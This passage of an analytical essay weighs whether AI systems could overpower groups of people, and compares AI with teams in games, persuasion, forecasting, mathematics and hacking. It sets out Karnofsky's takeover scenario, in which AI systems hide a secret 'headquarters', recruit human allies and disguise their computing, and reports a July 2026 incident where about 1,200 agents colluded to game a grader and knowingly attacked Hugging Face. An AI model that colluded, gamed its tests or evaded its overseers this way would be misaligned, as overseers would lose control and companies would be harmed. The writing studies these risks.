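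The same critic calculated that 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's annual output. Prices will fall, but a project that large would probably involve governments. They might train the system at secure military sites with their own power supplies and use it for weapons or surveillance rather than science. This would be a different route to the danger Karnofsky describes. The critic still found his conclusion plausible, though it didn't seem to require hundreds of millions of copies.

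A further difficulty is that people own the computers AI systems run on and can switch them off. Karnofsky replies that AI systems could set up a "headquarters", a property where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or make a company's computers appear to be doing normal work. He suggests that a huge population of AI systems could fit in a fairly small space, possibly underground.

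A huge population of digital workers would be less likely to go unnoticed because of the electricity it would need. OpenAI's computers used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which is enough for about 1.5 million average American homes. That works out at 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At Epoch AI's median estimate, one digital worker would need about 77 watts. Power companies would notice 300 million of them, which would need 23 gigawatts, or 12 times OpenAI's capacity. But 10,000 workers would need less than a megawatt and might look from outside like any other data centre customer.

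The large population in Karnofsky's argument would have to be working openly for people, while any group in hiding would be far smaller. Karnofsky expects most of the openly working systems to behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as people often do before a revolution. In that case, their numbers matter only if most of them would join the attempt.

### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

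An incident at OpenAI gives some evidence of whether copies would join in. On 8 July 2026 the company began a test of hacking ability that launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what happened. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier estimates Karnofsky had used, work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do. Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI let the three of them examine about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

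The trouble began when agents were unintentionally given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to trick the grading program into giving them a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the grading worked.

The agents organised themselves quickly. More than 50 joined the discussion within a few hours of the first message. One agent became an important coordinator, giving out about 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. The agents also developed rules about who was responsible for what and when others should stop. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have done alone.

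Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% soon joined it. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they wanted to help their "peers". This supports Dai's expectation that copies would cooperate readily, although not perfectly. Recruiters sometimes heavily pressured other agents to sacrifice their own scores, and coordination occasionally broke down into conflict. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to participate.

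The agents also shared a false belief that wasted days of their work. Within hours, they had found a general way to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the marking program would check how they had got those answers, so hundreds of agents spent most of their effort on making the cheating look legitimate. OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the investigators think the original method would have worked. Adding another thousand copies with the same false belief would not have helped, just as averaging more guesses doesn't remove an error they all share.

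The incident is much weaker evidence about a takeover. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their tasks were very similar, which gave them an obvious reason to work together that agents doing unrelated jobs for different companies might lack. Most of them ran on one internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, so the incident provides little evidence about whether systems from rival developers would collude.

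The investigators also could not tell how much coordination had helped the agents and how much it had distracted them. By 13 July the agents had still not found a general way to fool the marking program. Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, had stopped running around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators do not know, and activity then fell sharply. The group could not control how long its members kept working, as any population trying to overpower humanity would need to.

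The 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, but most of the others may never have found the discussion, so their absence doesn't show that they would have refused. The investigation did not cover whether agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or whether their behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. One LessWrong reader criticised the company for imposing such restrictive terms.

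### When copies fail together

Karnofsky considered whether a balance of power would protect people, since many companies and governments would have their own AI systems. He thought it would not if the systems shared goals that differed from ours and were willing to coordinate. The outcome would then depend on how many AI systems there were, and what resources they had, compared with people.

Whether AI systems would share hostile goals depends partly on whether their failures are independent. Suppose that each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of turning against people. If the chances are independent, about ten will turn and about 990 will be available to stop them. If all 1,000 are copies with the same flaw, there is a 99% chance that none will turn and a 1% chance that all of them will. The average number of hostile systems is ten in both cases, but only the second carries a real risk of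 leaving people without any AI help.

Amodei thinks real systems may be uncomfortably close to the second case. Developers across the industry use similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways, and because training is expensive, nearly all systems may derive from a few base models. He adds that even a small hostile minority could be dangerous if it used a technology that made attacking much easier than defending.

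Copying could also make people safer. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky describes a future in which AI systems do the equivalent of thousands of years of safety research in a few months. If safe systems then outnumbered dangerous ones, they could restrain the dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people usually keep criminals in check. This assumes that people can tell which systems are safe before they rely on them.

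Testing copies of an AI system one at a time may not show how they will behave as a group. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups, and that bad behaviour which develops during a task may spread across copies. OpenAI's agents began as separate workers, and many of those that joined the attack did so only after reading what the others had written. Testing each agent alone could have missed this, so a developer would also have to test what large groups do when their members can communicate.

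## What contests between AI and groups of people have shown

Most tests of AI compare it with people working alone. A system that beats a thousand people one at a time might still lose to the same people working together, so these tests are weak evidence about Grace's objection. A smaller number of results are more useful because the people cooperated, pooled their judgements or had years to build on earlier attempts.

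Some of these results also bear on two predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor made in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at some tasks, so they predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admitted that both predictions were imprecise, because it is hard to say how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or a habit of giving probabilities that are too high or too low.

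### Teams and professionals

In May 2017, five of China's leading Go players played AlphaGo as a team. They could discuss every move, and each side had about two and a half hours before it had to play faster. AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won. The five players could catch one another's mistakes, but a Go team plays not much better than its best member, and AlphaGo was already far stronger than any of them.

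Programming contests give a team more work to divide among its members. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems, and the best team solved 11. An OpenAI system solved all 12 within the same time limit, though it needed nine attempts at the hardest one, and OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it used. A Google system solved 10. The students were held back by a rule that each team share one computer. A team of twelve with a computer each could have worked on all the problems at once, but no such team took part.

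The best evidence about professionals comes from experiments on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

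The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All the groups except the randomly chosen laypeople competed for a top prize of £1,000.

| Persuaders | Number | Pay and preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
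| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | £12 an hour; none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 an hour; 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 an hour; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 an hour; three weeks' notice and about 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 an hour; about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

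The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance. (The 4.1 in the table comes from a separate analysis, in which the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0.) The differences between individuals were also small. The researchers estimated how persuasive each of 275 people was, and the most persuasive was still four points below the AI average.

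AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

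Every human persuader worked alone, so the experiments do not show what a team could do. If volume is what matters, five or six debaters writing at once could produce as many words as AI, provided somebody could combine their work quickly. A single debater could also paste in passages prepared in advance, but the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human side. The human persuaders also could not type while waiting for a reply, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that these rules may have slowed them. Because the contest was between AI and skilled individuals without tools, it is weaker evidence about the people Grace had in mind.

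Both effects had mostly faded five to ten months later. Among participants who replied to a follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers, who came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased the average donation by about 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

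These results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, because donating up to £1 to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the same objection to an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus. None of these experiments tested whether people could be persuaded to empty a bank account or hand over a password.

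However, the results count against the reasoning behind the prediction. If skilled people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI should not have shifted opinions about 55% further than elite debaters did. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI won by writing quickly and tirelessly, and that they had allowed for limited human patience. But limited patience is a serious constraint for a political campaign that wants to talk to millions of voters.

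### Forecasters, crowds and markets

A forecasting system can beat every person in a contest and still lose to the average of their forecasts, because averaging removes many individual errors. The forecasting website Metaculus publishes a "community prediction", a median of its users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. This median has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016, so it is much harder to beat than individual users are.

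The best-known AI victory was over individuals. On 5 September 2026 an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winner, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000 and were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches.

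Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes a contest from January to April 2026 between ten professional forecasters and the ten best of 173 AI bots. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts on 99 questions, using the median for yes-or-no questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half.

For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals was

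$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}\right)$$

where each *p* is the probability that a team gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could easily have been luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03. To put this in terms of a single question, if the professionals had given 70% to the correct answer, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots gave it 57%, and a score of −1.25 would mean 69%.

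Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, yet the professional and bot teams scored almost the same. One possible reason is that the professionals had already seen one another's forecasts, so averaging had less independent error to remove. Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals and that teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but that much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

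Other comparisons use superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast on the institute's continuing test of forecasting systems. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it used a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. It warned that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

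Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that study worked largely alone and rarely updated their predictions, although discussion and updating are essential to their normal method. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is fair here, since the study pooled people's forecasts without letting them work as a team. The Metaculus contest did let its professionals talk to each other, and the bots still nearly matched them.

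Prices on prediction markets are harder to beat, because they combine the judgement of everyone trading. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the current price for some questions, so a system can match the crowd just by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked at the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough data, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median.

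The correction is needed because 527 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 26 false winners even if every forecaster were only as good as the price. But the correction also makes a small, real advantage hard to detect. An earlier study, *AIA Forecaster* (2025), found that its AI system did worse than prices on busy markets but that combining the two did better than the price alone. The system must therefore have had some information the crowd lacked.

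A trader needs less than this, since finding a few mistaken prices is enough to make a profit. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch let its AI bet $100,000 on the prediction market Kalshi and had gained 6% since June. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

That is a return of about 55,000 times the stake. Someone making only fair bets would have at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of achieving it, so if a million people tried, up to 18 of them could succeed by luck. Few people bet so boldly, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. But a record picked out because it was exceptional is weak evidence about AI traders in general. It was also earned by a person using AI tools. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports another founder's claim to be beating the stock market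 by 25%. He believes the claim but notes that the result could be luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far, but only narrowly, because AI has roughly matched a team of professionals without clearly beating it. The Metaculus questions were not an exact test, since they covered many subjects besides geopolitics. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI could pass its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. A clear win over a team that could discuss the questions and use simple software would refute the prediction, unless "simple automated tools" included the AI forecasters themselves, because the human side could then copy the AI's answers.

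AI forecasts that were only as accurate as human ones would still matter, because they are much cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, whereas FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An organisation could then get forecasts for thousands of small decisions that would never justify hiring a team.

AI's accuracy on ordinary forecasting questions may not carry over to planning, which depends on knowing what would happen if somebody took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions. But in a test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still worse than top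 superforecasters at conditional questions. Competent AI forecasters also haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them over several years.

### Whole fields

When an AI works on a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, it is competing with everyone who has already tried to solve it. A solution is more impressive the more people have tried and the harder they have tried.

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. They have become an informal test of AI, though some claims of success have been wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten of them, but the model had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

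OpenAI had better evidence in August 2026, when it announced ten new results from its Astra model. The proofs were in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that a mathematician still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem, and that none of the results had been peer reviewed. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not disclose how many, how much people had helped, or what the failed attempts had cost, so outsiders could not calculate a success rate.

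In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a test that would count failures. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that he thought especially difficult and interesting. Each AI model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The models had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none.

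The whole test could cost at most $20,400 per model, far less than universities have spent on the mathematicians who studied these problems. The score may also understate what the models can do, because they have to write their proofs in Lean. A model might find a correct argument but reach the spending limit while proving standard results that Lean's library lacks.

By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a release by OpenAI that month. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. Only solutions from the benchmark's official runs, such as Astra's two, count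 towards a model's score. That score therefore measures what a model can do alone and cheaply, on a fixed budget, while the total of 17 indicates whether the problems could be solved at all.

People have given some of these problems far more attention than others. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved earlier were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, and that the solutions were straightforward changes to well-known methods. In those cases AI mostly did work that nobody had got around to. But a few were famous, including the unit distance conjecture, which had been the subject of many papers before an OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. Bloom chose the 68 partly to avoid obscure problems, and most had received a great deal of attention over several decades.

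Nobody has recorded how many hours that attention amounted to. If ten mathematicians a year each spent a month on a problem for 50 years, they would have done about 42 years of full-time work, far less than one might expect from the phrase "the whole field." A large population of AI systems could do that much work quickly, even if each was only as good as a mathematician. AI could also build on the mathematicians' results, so the contest compared people's past efforts with those of a machine that had access to them.

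These results are close to the case in Grace's footnote, where a machine solves a problem too hard for any living mathematician. That case was hypothetical until recently, but AI has now solved some problems that specialists had tried to solve for decades, even though it had far less effect on the rest of the economy. Mathematicians can use AI too, but so far they have mostly checked and explained what it found.

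Old software flaws are a similar test, because reviewers may have had decades to notice them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000.

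It is harder to say whom the model beat in this case. Thousands of people may have used or contributed to a program without anyone looking carefully at the faulty line. People can divide the work of searching code, so a large enough team of experts might have found the flaw if paid to look. The result shows how cheap such a search has become, but not that human reviewers couldn't have done it.

### Organisations

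Unlike an unsolved problem or an old piece of software, an organisation can notice an attack and respond to it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can take over a simulated company network that it built. The institute estimated that the 32-step attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

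The network had no security staff and no software to block suspicious activity, and setting off an alarm had no consequences for the model. The result shows that AI can carry out a long attack, but not that it can beat a company that is trying to stop it. Newer models may well complete the attack more often, but that would not show they can beat an active defense either.

The July attack on Hugging Face involved a real company, but it was not a controlled test, and about 700 agents took part. Nobody can estimate from it how often one system, or a group of them, would succeed against a typical company.

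Running a business is a different kind of contest, because customers and suppliers look after their own interests. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal let an AI system made by Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs run a vending machine in its newsroom. Dozens of journalists tried to talk it into bad deals. It gave away much of its stock, agreed to buy a PlayStation and lost hundreds of dollars. The trial is a rare example of a group of people actively working against an AI system. They won easily, with the advantage that each person could try a different trick and only one had to work. Most customers would not try so hard to bankrupt a shop, though, and newer systems may be harder to fool.

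Once AI starts dealing with the public, thousands of people can look for its weaknesses, which reverses an attacker's usual advantage.

Research organisations do work that is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers written for a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

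Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and the original authors may have been hard to please because they had already answered the questions themselves. Still, these cases differ sharply from mathematics, where a proof is right or wrong and a computer can check it. Researchers have to judge whether an experiment answers an interesting question convincingly. AI has done best against groups where it could check its own work or practise on many examples.

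The table below sets out the main contests, the kind of task each one involved, and what it left untested.

| Human side | Kind of task | Result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Go professionals playing together | Close to best-member | AI won | Nothing important; AI is now far ahead |
| Teams of three programmers | Separate problems with checkable answers | AI solved 12, the best team 11 | A larger team with a computer for each member |
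| Debaters and canvassers, each working alone | Persuasion in which volume helps | AI won, except when limited to human speed and length | A team with prepared text; persuading people to do something costly |
| Ten professional forecasters, pooled | Averaging | No clear difference | Forecasts over several years; conditional forecasts |
| Traders, through market prices | Averaging, with money at stake | No forecaster clearly beat the price on ForecastBench | AI funds chosen in advance and followed for years |
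| Mathematicians' past work on 68 conjectures | Best-member, or built up in stages | Astra solved 2 on a fixed budget; 17 solved by anyone by 29 October 2026 | A large human team working on the same problems at the same time |
| Past reviewers of old software | A search that people can divide | AI found flaws up to 27 years old | A well-paid team searching the same code |
| A simulated company network | Weakest-member | AI completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts | The same attack against active defenders |
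| Journalists dealing with an AI shopkeeper | Weakest-member, with AI defending | The journalists won | A recent system running a large business |
| Authors of two research papers | Open-ended research | The authors rejected AI's results | Enough projects, with independent judges, to measure a success rate |
| A government or large company using its own AI to resist | All of these | No controlled contest | Everything |
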